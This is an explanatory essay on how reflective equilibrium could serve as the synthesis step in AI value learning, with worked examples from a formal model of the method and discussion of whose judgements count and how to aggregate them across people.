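# Hidden value choices when an AI value learner uses reflective equilibrium to synthesise human values

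## Reflective equilibrium and the synthesis step in value learning

Reflective equilibrium is a method in moral philosophy for bringing a person's particular judgements and general principles into agreement by adjusting each to the other. The term also refers to the resulting state of agreement. Philosophers developed the method for people examining their own views. Some proposals for teaching human values to an AI include a step that must turn many conflicting judgements into one usable set of values, and reflective equilibrium is a natural candidate for that step.

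Suppose Maria believes that people must keep their promises. She has promised to have dinner with a friend, but on her way out she finds her neighbour with a broken wrist. She drives him to hospital and misses the dinner, and she is sure that she did the right thing. Her principle and her judgement now conflict. She could give up the judgement and conclude that she should have gone to dinner. She could amend the principle so that people must keep their promises unless someone close by needs urgent help. Or she could replace the principle with a shorter, broader one, such as "do whatever prevents the most harm".

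The broad principle also implies that Maria should have skipped dinner to work an extra shift for a charity that saves lives abroad, which she had always thought a poor excuse for letting down a friend. So she has to adjust again, either by accepting that she should have worked the shift or by returning to the amended promise rule. She goes back and forth until none of the views she accepts conflict. Logic alone does not determine which option she should take, and she may never notice that she made a choice.

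The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this back-and-forth in the 1950s, when writing about logic. He argued that rules of inference are justified by fitting the inferences people accept, and those inferences by fitting the rules. When the two conflict, people change whichever they are more willing to give up. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls wanted to begin only from "considered" judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer.

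Rawls distinguished two versions of the goal. In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her starting judgements, making only small corrections to those judgements. In a wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about, for example, psychology, economics or what a person is. She may give up any of her starting judgements in the process. Rawls endorsed the wide version, and most moral philosophers have followed him.

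Norman Daniels divided wide reflective equilibrium into three layers (considered judgements, principles and background theories) and required the background theories to have some independent support. Maria might defend the amended promise rule with a theory that promises exist to let people rely on each other in ordinary life, and that ordinary life makes allowance for emergencies. The theory strengthens her rule if she holds it because of what she knows about how people cooperate. If her only reason for holding it is her judgement that she was right to drive to the hospital, she has counted that judgement twice.

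Taken literally, Rawls's wide method requires a survey of every principle to which one might plausibly conform one's judgements, with all the relevant arguments. He doubted that anyone could complete it. A philosopher can treat the full survey as an ideal and compare a few familiar theories, but a computer program needs a finite list of things to compare and a rule for comparing them.

### What a value learner has to put together

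A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of receiving a finished goal. Petersen explains in *Machines learning values* (2020) that human values seem too complex for anyone to write in code, so the best hope may be a machine that learns them.

Learning human values takes more than watching what people do. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, co-wrote a paper proving that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour alone. For example, a man who says he wants to be thin and then eats a slice of cake may be a rational cake-lover who misreports his wishes, or a sincere dieter with a weak will. The designer (whoever fixes the procedure before it runs, whether a person, a team or a company) has to supply an assumption before the machine can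 draw any conclusion, and that assumption already shapes the result.

Armstrong's response was a research agenda, published in June 2019, for turning one person's preferences into a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a score. He explained it in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He looks for preferences in the small mental models people use when they think of one thing as better than another. Someone planning a trip to the cinema pictures the film, herself, and a friend who either comes along or does not, and she prefers the version with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference, because it is clear about that one choice but leaves out nearly everything else she cares about. To collect more partial preferences, the system would ask short hypothetical questions, since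 a long and leading one can create the preference it was meant to detect.

The system then sorts the partial preferences it has found. Some are about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. Others are about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true. Others are meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how to combine them.

What remains is the synthesis step, the part of a value learner that combines many partial, conflicting judgements into one set of values it can act on. Armstrong's default for preferences about the world is arithmetic. The system stretches each partial preference to cover situations beyond the one in which it arose, puts them all on a common scale, multiplies each by how strongly the person feels it, and adds them up. For the common scale he uses a convention in which the best outcome scores 1 and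 the average outcome scores 0:

normalised score = (raw score − average score) / (best score − average score)

Suppose Maria has three options for her evening, which score 10, 7 and 1 on her wish to keep the promise and 0, 8 and 10 on her wish to help the neighbour. Each wish's scores average 6.

| Option | Promise, normalised | Help, normalised | Total, equal strengths (0.5 and 0.5) | Total, help stronger (0.2 and 0.8) |
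|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to dinner | 1.00 | −1.50 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| Drop him at hospital, arrive late | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Stay with him, miss dinner | −1.25 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.55 |

When the preferences are equally strong, the compromise wins. Armstrong expects this to happen in general, because few human preferences are exact opposites. When the wish to help is four times as strong, Maria stays at the hospital. The scale used to compare strengths is also a choice, and Armstrong admits he found no intrinsically good way to normalise preferences, only several that seem acceptable.

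Armstrong treats identity preferences differently because he thinks they are more fragile. A plain sum would let a large gain on one make up for the collapse of another, so he combines them with a smoothed minimum, a formula that stays close to the lowest score. All of these are defaults that strong meta-preferences can override. Where a person has no strong meta-preferences, the defaults ensure that the process still yields an answer. Armstrong wants that answer to be adequate and does not claim that it is ideal. He put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at about 10 per cent.

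Armstrong notes that none of this is reflective equilibrium, and he gives two main reasons for avoiding it. First, simple or completely flat preferences are very easy to make consistent, so a procedure aimed at consistency will tend to discard much of what a person cares about. Second, self-consistency is a local test. Each new version of a person's morality is judged by its own standards, so a long chain of small improvements can end anywhere. He gives the example of a man who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved version of him extends compassion a little further, to insects and eventually to rocks, and the final version removes human beings because of the damage they do to mountains. Armstrong wants a result that is both consistent and close to the person's starting values.

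These are good objections to a method that requires only consistency, but they have less force against some versions that philosophers defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long disagreement on this point. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgements a presumption in their favour, while Michael DePaul allows a person to abandon them wholesale, as in a moral conversion. A procedure that follows Elgin has the kind of anchor Armstrong asks for, and the best-developed formal model of the method also has one, as a term in its scoring rule.

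Reflective equilibrium also lets Maria come to think that her belief that promises bind her even in an emergency was a mistake. A weighted sum would keep that belief in the total permanently, even if other beliefs outweighed it. Reflective equilibrium also gives her principles that apply to cases she has never considered. This is valuable because Armstrong regards gaps as the hardest feature of human values, harder than their contradictions or their tendency to change. His example is a race of beings bred to want slavery, a case where familiar convictions about coercion, consent and enjoyment conflict. He has since taken a different approach to the problem, and AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his work on how an AI could sensibly extend a concept to situations unlike those in which it learned the concept.

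### Found or constructed

Both ways of filling in the synthesis step raise the question of what would make the output correct. On one view, the person already has a complete set of true preferences, hidden under confusion and bad habits, and the machine has to discover it. The procedure is then a measuring instrument, and a poor setting produces an error that a better instrument could in principle expose. On the other view, the person has only the fragments, and the procedure constructs the complete set from them, so there is no complete set to measure until the procedure has run.

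Armstrong takes the second view, so he speaks of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. One reader noted in the comments on his agenda that, on this view, once the designer has chosen a learning procedure and a model of the human, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against. In *Goodhart*, an essay in a series on value learning, Charlie Steiner argues that even complete knowledge of the state of someone's brain would allow several accounts of what that person wants, and that more than one of them could be acceptable.

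A dispute over Armstrong's method shows why the difference matters in practice. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, objects that he relies too heavily on hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers stopped designing features by hand and gave large models more computing power, and value learning might improve in the same way. In the interview, Armstrong answers that the comparison fails. Researchers who build an image classifier know what success looks like, so they can try different settings and keep whatever works. One such setting controls how strongly a program prefers simple patterns to a close fit with its data. For human values, he says, "there is no ideal outcome to compare with", so the data cannot show that a stronger preference for simplicity would be better.

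More data would not remove the difficulty. In the exchange that follows the reply, one participant observes that training data never determine how to generalise beyond them, and that this information has to come from the model and the training procedure. Asking the person to judge the synthesised values does not settle the matter either. Armstrong expects most people to reject any set of values a computer gives them, simply because it came from a computer.

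Moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, can fairly object that Armstrong has assumed their view is false. If they are right, a faithful synthesis of Maria's preferences could be badly wrong. Armstrong replies that no realist theory comes with a working method for finding the values it posits, and that it would be dangerous to build a machine on the assumption that someone will find one. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute realism. Still, a realist who builds a value learner today has to start from the same fragments of human judgement, and has no agreed list of moral truths to check the result against.

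Some syntheses would still be wrong by any standard that Maria or her neighbours could recognise, such as one that ignored her horror of cruelty. Armstrong therefore requires that no reasonable variation in the procedure lead to disaster, though such variations may change the outcome a great deal. If someone is torn between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness, a powerful AI might build very different worlds for a 45–55 split and for a 55–45 split. Armstrong's hope and design goal is that she would find both worlds acceptable once all her other preferences are included. He judges acceptability informally, by people's present preferences. Even if he is right, the procedure's settings still determine which of the acceptable worlds she gets.

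If values are constructed, then, the settings of the procedure help to determine what a person's values are taken to be. Armstrong accepts this for his own method. "Any method has to make a lot of choices," he says, and he tries to write down as many of his as he can so that other people can see them. With reflective equilibrium in the synthesis step, four choices do most of the work, and Maria has already met all of them:

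- **Inputs.** Whose judgements count, and which ones? Her confidence about the hospital presumably does, but her vaguer feeling about the charity shift might not, and her friend may see the evening differently.
- **Weights.** How much does a simple principle count against faithfulness to the judgements she began with? "Prevent the most harm" is shorter than a promise rule with an exception, and it overturns more of what she believes.
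- **Stopping.** When is the adjusting finished? Had she stopped before thinking of the charity, the broad principle would have looked fine.
- **Ties.** If the amended promise rule and the broad principle can each be made to fit equally well, after different sacrifices, which one should the machine act on?

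## A formal model of reflective equilibrium, with a worked example

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, put the method into a form that a computer can run. Their model has a list of everything a person could believe about a topic, a score for each combination of beliefs and principles, and a rule for moving from one combination to a better one. They were answering critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium was too vague to state consistently. The paper is about a philosophical method, not AI, but its model suits the synthesis step well because each choice that Maria made without noticing appears in it as a number or a rule that somebody had to pick.

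### Sentences and the links between them

The model represents a topic as a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences and their negations. A sentence missing at the start cannot be added later. Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven bare symbols, s1 to s7, and a few logical links between them. The symbols can stand for any sentences with the same links. Suppose they stand for claims about how an AI assistant should treat its user, and a value learner has asked Maria what she thinks of them.

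| | Sentence | If s1 is true | If s2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | The assistant should always follow the user's choices about their own life. | – | false |
| s2 | The assistant should always serve the user's long-term welfare. | false | – |
| s3 | It is right to keep the user's diary from relatives. | true | open |
| s4 | It is right to help the user plan a dangerous climb. | true | false |
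| s5 | It is right to give the user a true test result on request. | true | true |
| s6 | It is right to refuse to place a ruinous bet for the user. | false | true |
| s7 | It is right to give the user a medicine reminder nobody asked for. | open | true |

The principle about choices, s1, implies s3, s4 and s5, because in each case the user has decided something and the assistant goes along with it. It also implies not-s6, since refusing to place the bet would override the user's decision. It implies nothing about the reminder, because the user has made no choice there.

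The welfare principle, s2, implies s5, s6 and s7. It also implies not-s4, because the climb could kill the user. It implies nothing about the diary, since relatives who read it might help the user or do harm. s1 and s2 are inconsistent, because they imply opposite judgements about the climb and the bet.

Some of these links are open to dispute. For example, a true test result might badly distress a frail patient, so the welfare principle might not always support telling them. But in the model the links are fixed, like the pool. They are arguments with premises and a conclusion, and the designer must supply them all before the run.

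Beisbart and colleagues concede that their model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium, because it contains commitments and principles but not the background theories that wide reflective equilibrium includes. They suggest that background theories could instead help determine which arguments count as valid. A theory of how patients cope with bad news, for instance, would then limit what Maria can consistently believe without ever appearing in the pool. This is reasonable for a philosopher who knows which theories she has assumed. In a value learner, however, Maria could never weigh the designer's psychological theory against her own judgements, because she would meet it only as a fact about which sentences follow from which.

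### Commitments and theories

Maria's commitments are the sentences in the pool that she accepts. She need not have a view on every sentence. In the model, she cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can conflict in less obvious ways, since people's commitments do. For example, she could accept both s2 and s4 until she works out that they conflict.

A theory is a fully consistent set of sentences from the pool. These sentences are its principles, and any sentence in the pool may serve as one, even a verdict on a single case. A theory's content is everything its principles imply. The content of the theory {s1}, whose only principle is s1, consists of s1, s3, s4, s5, not-s6 and not-s2. A state of the model consists of one set of commitments and one theory, which may conflict.

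### The three measures

The model scores a state on account, systematicity and faithfulness. All three use the same curve:

G(x) = 1 − x²

Here x measures how much has gone wrong, so a perfect state gets G(0) = 1. For account and faithfulness, the program compares two sets of sentences by going through the pool one sentence at a time. It treats a sentence and its negation as one item, which makes N = 7 items in Maria's case. D is the sum of the penalties for each mismatch.

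| What the program finds for a sentence | Account: commitments compared with the theory's content | Faithfulness: initial commitments compared with current ones |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, or no view in either set | 0 | 0 |
| A view only in the theory's content, or only in the current commitments | 0.3 | 0 |
| A view only in the commitments, or only in the initial commitments | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite views | 1 | 1 |

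If C stands for the current commitments, C₀ for the initial ones and T for the theory, the measures are:

account: A(C, T) = G(D(C, content of T) / N), with penalties 0, 0.3, 1, 1

systematicity: S(T) = G((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content of T)

faithfulness: F(C | C₀) = G(D(C₀, C) / N), with penalties 0, 0, 1, 1

A theory with no principles gets a systematicity of 0.

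Account is the only measure that connects the theory to the commitments. It falls when Maria believes something her theory does not imply, and falls by less when her theory implies something she does not yet believe. Beisbart and colleagues include the smaller penalty to give her a reason to accept the consequences of what she already thinks. They argue for including this penalty but not for setting it at 0.3.

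Faithfulness is the anchor that Armstrong found missing from reflective equilibrium. It penalises lost commitments but not new ones. The model's designers give two reasons for it. Maria's initial judgements have some credibility of their own, and they also fix what the inquiry is about, so a theory that abandons them all has probably changed the subject. A less obvious decision is to penalise reversing a judgement exactly as much as dropping it. If Maria starts out sure that the assistant may refuse the bet, the penalty is the same whether she ends with no opinion about the bet or convinced that refusing is wrong.

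The achievement function Z combines the measures into one score:

Z(C, T | C₀) = αA × A(C, T) + αS × S(T) + αF × F(C | C₀)

The three α's are the weights, and they add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. *Abstract and Core Classes*, the documentation for a Python version of the model called re-models, lists these weights and the penalties above as the defaults.

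The square in G also means that small departures carry little penalty, but the penalty rises quickly as departures grow. With seven sentences, the first full mismatch lowers account or faithfulness by 1/49, the second by a further 3/49 and the third by a further 5/49. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in the *Introduction* to a technical report on the model, point out that nobody has given a reason for the square, and they also test a linear version, G(x) = 1 − x.

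### How the model revises a state

A run begins with Maria's initial commitments. The program holds these fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest Z. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the set of commitments that gives the highest Z, and it keeps alternating between these two steps. If several options tie for the highest Z, it keeps the current one if that is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The run ends when neither step changes anything.

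The model measures the faithfulness of each revision of the commitments against what Maria believed at the start. Armstrong's example of runaway compassion, in which each improved version of a man is checked only against the version just before, therefore does not carry over directly, because in this model small departures from her initial beliefs add up to a larger penalty. This protection depends on one line of the specification. re-models' *Introduction of using the package rethon*, a tutorial for the Python code, shows how to rewrite a single function so that faithfulness is measured against the previous round's commitments instead. The result stays the same in the tutorial's small test case, but nothing in the altered version would keep a longer run near its starting point.

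These revisions take a lot of computing. Maria can accept, reject or have no view on each sentence, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments, and the program compares all of them at every revision. A published reconstruction of a philosophical article on runaway trolleys needed 25 sentences, which would mean roughly 850 billion candidates each time, according to the *Summary* of Freivogel and Cacean's report. A value learner covering more than one narrow topic could not compare every set and would need a shortcut, such as changing one sentence at a time.

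Three terms describe where a run can end or ought to end:

- A **fixed point** is a state that neither a change of theory nor a change of commitments, made alone, would improve. Z never falls during a run and the number of states is finite, so every run reaches a fixed point.
- A **global optimum** is a state that no other possible state beats on Z. A fixed point can fall short of this, because the only way to something better may be to change the theory and the commitments at once.
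- A **full equilibrium** is a global optimum in which the commitments are exactly what the theory implies, with nothing left over on either side.

Of the three, full equilibrium comes closest to what philosophers have usually meant by reflective equilibrium. A high Z score does not guarantee it, because a simpler theory or more faithful commitments can make up for a poorer match between theory and commitments. When Freivogel and Cacean ran the model and three variants on thousands of randomly generated problems, full equilibria made up a rather low share of the outcomes, so Maria's example is tidier than the typical case.

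### Maria's five judgements

Suppose Maria accepts all five verdicts on cases (s3 to s7) but has not thought about either general principle. She would keep the diary private, help with the climb, tell the user the test result, refuse the bet and give the reminder. Many people would probably agree on all five.

Her judgements are consistent with each other, but together they rule out both principles. Her view of the bet is incompatible with s1, and her view of the climb is incompatible with s2. To accept either principle, she has to give up the judgement that conflicts with it.

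In one state, her theory is {s1} and her commitments are exactly its content. She keeps her judgements about the diary, the climb and the test result, reverses her judgement about the bet, and no longer has a view on the reminder. Nothing lowers account, since her commitments match the content, or systematicity, since the theory has only one principle. The two initial commitments she has lost, on the bet and the reminder, each carry a penalty of 1.

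account = 1 − (0/7)² = 1

systematicity = 1 − (0/6)² = 1

faithfulness = 1 − (2/7)² = 1 − 4/49 ≈ 0.918

Z = 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.918 ≈ 0.992

The theory {s2} does equally well. With matching commitments, Maria keeps her judgements about the test result, the bet and the reminder. She reverses her judgement about the climb and loses her view on the diary. Two initial commitments are again gone, so Z is about 0.992.

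She could also keep all five judgements. Since s1 and s2 are excluded, and no other sentence in the pool implies any of the five, each has to be its own principle. The theory then has five principles and a content of seven sentences: the five judgements, not-s1 and not-s2. If she also accepts those two negations, account and faithfulness are perfect, and the only loss is in systematicity.

systematicity = 1 − (4/7)² = 1 − 16/49 ≈ 0.673

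Z = 0.35 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.673 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.820

The table compares these states with some others that she might prefer.

| Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {s1} | exactly its content | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| {s2} | exactly its content | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| {s1} | its content, plus the reminder | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| {s1, s7} | exactly its content | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
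| {s5} | only s5 | 1 | 1 | 0.673 | 0.967 |
| {s3, s4, s5, s6, s7} | exactly its content | 1 | 0.673 | 1 | 0.820 |

The top two states are the only global optima. A second principle lowers the score by at least 0.55 × 1/49, or about 0.011, through reduced systematicity. The {s1} state loses only about 0.008 in total, so no theory with two or more principles can score as high. Among theories with a single principle, {s1} and {s2} each imply three of Maria's judgements, and no other implies more than one. In both top states the commitments are exactly the theory's content, so both are full equilibria. When re-models ran its code on this structure from the same five starting commitments and followed every random choice, the runs ended only in these two states. A random draw determines which of the two a single run reaches.

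The result does not depend on the unexplained square. With the straight-line version of G, {s1} and {s2} still tie for first place, at about 0.971, and the five-principle theory drops to about 0.686.

So on the published settings, Maria's starting position scores far below two positions that each overturn some of it, even though it is consistent and many people share it. An assistant that acted on the {s1} state would place the ruinous bet, and one that acted on the {s2} state would refuse to help with the climb. Beisbart and colleagues find such results plausible. They think the optimum looks better justified than the starting point, because a few principles now support the remaining commitments and the discarded ones were poorly connected to the rest. That is persuasive if one expects a single principle to lie behind good judgements about an assistant. A pluralist, who thinks that respect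 for choices and concern for welfare both matter and that neither reduces to the other, would say that Maria was right at the start and that the score penalises her for it.

Some of the margins are tiny. Maria could adopt {s1} and keep the reminder as a conviction that her theory does not explain, which many people would find more sensible than giving it up. That state scores 0.991, and the state in which she gives up the reminder scores only about 0.001 higher. A modest change to the weights would reverse the order.

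The {s5} row supports Armstrong's complaint that a procedure like this favours simple values over rich ones. In that state Maria has given up four of her five judgements and believes only that the assistant should report test results truthfully. The state still scores 0.967, well above the one in which she keeps everything, because the formula for systematicity gives a perfect 1 to every theory with exactly one principle, whether that principle settles six sentences or only itself. Freivogel and Cacean's *Summary* lists this as a shortcoming of the model. They tested several replacement formulas against six properties that a measure of systematicity should have. The best had five, and they did not recommend a switch. {s5} still scores below {s1} because of faithfulness, but only by 0.025.

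The five-principle theory also does badly for a reason that has little to do with Maria. The model counts principles by counting sentences, so the score depends on which sentences the pool contains. If the designer had added one long sentence stating all five of her judgements, a theory with that sentence as its only principle would imply everything she believes and incur no penalty, and Z would be exactly 1. Beisbart and colleagues answer that this works only if the pool contains such combined sentences, and that whoever sets up the pool can leave complicated principles out. This is sensible, but somebody then has to decide what counts as complicated before the model can measure simplicity. The pool might or might not include "Follow the user's choices unless they would be ruined", and Maria's result could depend on whether it does.

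### Other ways to formalise the method

Other philosophers have formalised the same idea with different mathematics. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, treat it as the problem of sorting sentences into accepted and rejected. A positive constraint joins two sentences that support each other, and is satisfied when Maria accepts both or rejects both. A negative constraint joins two sentences that conflict, and is satisfied when she accepts one and rejects the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the best sorting satisfies the greatest total weight. Their model has no separate theory and no special reward for having few principles. Dellsén (2024), in *Probabilifying reflective equilibrium*, uses credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. In his model, Maria accepts whatever follows from the most probable theory that answers all her questions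 on the topic. Simplicity helps a theory only to the extent that her own credences make simpler theories more probable.

Maria's final view on the medicine reminder can depend on the choice of formalism, even if she settles on s1 in all three models. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, she ends with no view on the reminder, because s1 implies nothing about it. In the sorting model, with equal weights on all the links and no added constraint in favour of her initial judgements, she has to reject it. Its only link is a positive constraint with the welfare principle, which she has rejected, so the constraint is satisfied only if she rejects the reminder too. In Dellsén's model, her theory has to include an answer about the reminder, and she keeps the reminder if she thinks it is probably right even when s1 is true.

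## Whose judgements go in, and in what form

Maria's two full equilibria follow from material the designer prepared before the program ran. The designer chose to ask Maria, took five of her judgements at face value, and wrote the seven sentences she could have a view on. In her example, very small changes to this material can change the resulting values.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the decisions behind any AI meant to follow society's views into three: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what each person's views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The formal model of reflective equilibrium needs a fourth decision, about which sentences and implications go into the sentence pool. This decision limits everybody at once, because nobody in the model can hold a view for which the pool has no sentence, though one could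 still treat it as part of measurement.

Baum argues that a designer cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because they concern how the AI would work out the answer. Elections have the same problem. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A value learner could poll people on who ought to have a say, but it would already need a list of people to poll.

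### Which people count

In this example, P is a keen climber who lives alone, and Q looks after an elderly father who gambles. When the value learner queries them about the assistant, P accepts s3 (keep the diary private), s4 (help with the climb) and s5 (give the test result). Q accepts s5, s6 (refuse the bet) and s7 (give the reminder). Neither has a view on anything else in the pool.

If only P has standing, the global optimum is {s1}, and the assistant always follows the user's choices. If only Q has standing, it is {s2}, and the assistant always serves the user's welfare. Both states get the maximum score of 1, because in each case a single principle implies everything the person believed. The designer could not tell from either result that someone had been left out.

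Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They gain from speed, while everyone else bears the pollution, so giving standing only to the occupants favours fast driving. One study he cites found that a car's programming alone could change its energy efficiency by 13 per cent.

It is harder to decide whether to include children, future people and AIs. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and elections exclude them. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, but nobody can ask for their judgements, so someone has to speak for them. A sufficiently advanced AI might also deserve standing, and its owner could then copy it until the copies outvoted all humans. Baum finds it hard to justify excluding the copies merely because they would win, and compares such a rule to apartheid. A designer who leaves these groups out without considering them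 has still made a choice about them.

### Which of their judgements count

People rarely have one settled set of views for a machine to record. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value a future gain than a present one. The discount rates ran from −6 per cent, which makes later gains worth more, to infinity, which makes them worth nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what people stood to gain, but much of it seems to have come from how the studies measured the rates. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car could learn to speed by copying her driving, or to save energy by asking her how people ought to drive, and either result could be defended as her true view.

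A designer who asks people for their judgements still has to decide which answers to keep. The best-known filter is Rawls's restriction to considered judgements. It requires people to be calm, have nothing to gain and have some confidence in the judgement, as Rechnitzer and Schmidt explain in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022). The filter is appealing because people often explain their mistakes by saying that they were angry or had an interest in the outcome. It also leaves fewer judgements to work through.

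Suppose Maria's brother once lost his savings on a bet, and she still gets upset when she thinks about gambling. Her judgement about the bet, s6, then fails the condition that she is calm. Or suppose she is a climber who would like such an assistant for herself. Her judgement about the climb, s4, then fails the condition that she has nothing to gain. The table shows what happens when the designer removes any one of her five judgements before the run without changing the weights.

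| Removed | Initial commitments lost under {s1} | Initial commitments lost under {s2} | Global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | s6, s7 | s3, s4 | tie |
| s3 (diary) | s6, s7 | s4 | {s2} |
| s4 (climb) | s6, s7 | s3 | {s2} |
| s5 (test result) | s6, s7 | s3, s4 | tie |
| s6 (bet) | s7 | s3, s4 | {s1} |
| s7 (reminder) | s6 | s3, s4 | {s1} |

A state that loses one initial commitment scores about 0.998, and a state that loses two scores about 0.992, so four of the five possible removals break the tie. The result is especially odd when the designer removes s6, Maria's opinion that the assistant should refuse the bet. The designer sets it aside as unreliable, but the program then adopts the opposite opinion, that the assistant should place the bet, because s1 implies it.

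Philosophers have objected to the filter on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz argued in 1982 that the filter may defeat its own purpose. Rawls wanted to describe people's moral capacity, and a description that leaves out some of the judgements this capacity produces may well be inaccurate. If Maria lacks confidence in a judgement, she will probably give it up during the adjustment, but that is no reason to exclude it at the start.

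Carl Knight illustrates the distortion in his chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2017). He imagines firmly believing that the state should protect its citizens from terrorism, and believing less firmly in rights to privacy, to a public trial, and not to be detained too long before trial. A filter for confidence removes all three beliefs about rights. The remaining belief supports principles that allow almost any breach of civil rights, although most of his original judgements opposed such breaches.

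Knight rejects only the condition that the person be confident, and he would still exclude judgements made in the heat of the moment. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the whole filter. They worry about the condition that the person have nothing to gain, because someone who thinks "I am being treated unfairly here" always has something to gain. A strict filter would therefore remove what the victims of an injustice know about it. A milder one would ask whether the victims would still judge the treatment unfair if it affected somebody else, but Rechnitzer and Schmidt think even the raw complaint should go in, since the process can correct only the judgements it includes. They add that any filter needs a justification, which has to come from a round of reflective equilibrium without that filter.

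These reasons are convincing for a person reflecting on her own views, but they carry over less easily to a program. Knight can do without a filter for confidence because people tend to give up their weaker judgements first, so firm ones get more weight automatically. The model of Beisbart and colleagues gives every initial commitment the same weight. They acknowledge this limitation and say they left out differences in strength to keep the number of adjustable settings low. In such a model, Maria's passing hunch about the reminder counts as much as her certainty about the diary, unless a filter removes the hunch altogether. A designer who agrees with Raz and Knight therefore has to add strengths to the model and find a way to measure them.

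### Merging people before or after the adjustment

Suppose the designer counts the judgements of both P and Q. These judgements do not conflict, and Maria holds all of them. The designer can merge the two sets and run the program once, or run it separately for each person and merge the results. The second method produces the following views.

| | P at the start | P at the end | Q at the start | Q at the end |
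|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (follow choices) | no view | accepts | no view | rejects |
| s2 (serve welfare) | no view | rejects | no view | accepts |
| s3 (diary) | accepts | accepts | no view | no view |
| s4 (climb) | accepts | accepts | no view | rejects |
| s5 (test result) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| s6 (bet) | no view | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| s7 (reminder) | no view | no view | accepts | accepts |

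Neither has given up any judgements, and they now contradict each other on four of the seven sentences. The disagreement comes entirely from the principles. P had no opinion about the bet until s1 supplied one.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured how often this happens. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences, gave each set two random starting positions, and ran the model from both with the weights at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. He then compared the end states in the 3,940 cases where both runs reached at least one full equilibrium. Some starting positions led to several, so there were 7,368 pairs. He called two positions compatible if a person could hold both without contradiction, given the arguments.

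| Starting pair | Ended compatible | Ended incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible (517 pairs) | 83% | 17% |
| Incompatible (6,851 pairs) | 27% | 73% |

Overall, the share of compatible pairs rose from 7 to 31 per cent, so in these simulations the adjustment created agreement far more often than disagreement. With the weights used for Maria, the share rose from 18 to 57 per cent. Freivogel thinks the preference for systematic theories explains the increase, because it leaves fewer theories for people to disagree about.

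That is good news for anyone who hopes that reflection brings people together, though the figure somewhat overstates how often it resolves disagreements. Freivogel counts a pair as incompatible if either person's own starting commitments are inconsistent, which is common when a computer picks them at random. Some of the 27 per cent must therefore be pairs who had no dispute with each other and only tidied up their own views. For a value learner the 17 per cent may matter more, since real people who answer questions about an assistant probably start with more in common than random positions do. Freivogel explains that in these cases only very unsystematic theories could cover both people's starting commitments, so each person chose a tidier theory that ruled out the other's. This explanation also fits P and Q, because the only theory that covers everything is the low-scoring one with five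 principles.

Merging first avoids the contradiction, but it puts all the losses on one person, which the score does not measure. The merged set is exactly Maria's starting position, so the optima are again {s1} and {s2}, each of which means giving up two judgements. Under {s1} both of the lost judgements are Q's, and under {s2} both are P's. Maria at least gets a simple principle in exchange for the two judgements she gives up, but if the program settles on {s1}, Q loses two judgements for a principle that only P had any reason to want.

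In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, such as combining several values, from social aggregation, which deals with differences between people. They observe that social aggregation is often implicit in work on value alignment. A designer who merges P and Q before the run also aggregates socially without saying so, because the program then treats a difference between two people as a conflict within one mind.

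In a short post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong proposes to synthesise each person's preferences first and then add up the results, weighted by some measure of intensity. He notes that because people have many preferences about each other, a plain sum may give a majority too much power over how everyone else lives. He could delete all preferences about other people, but this would also delete the wish that others have basic rights. He could instead delete only the hostile ones, but he would then have to distinguish wanting high status for oneself from wanting others to have less.

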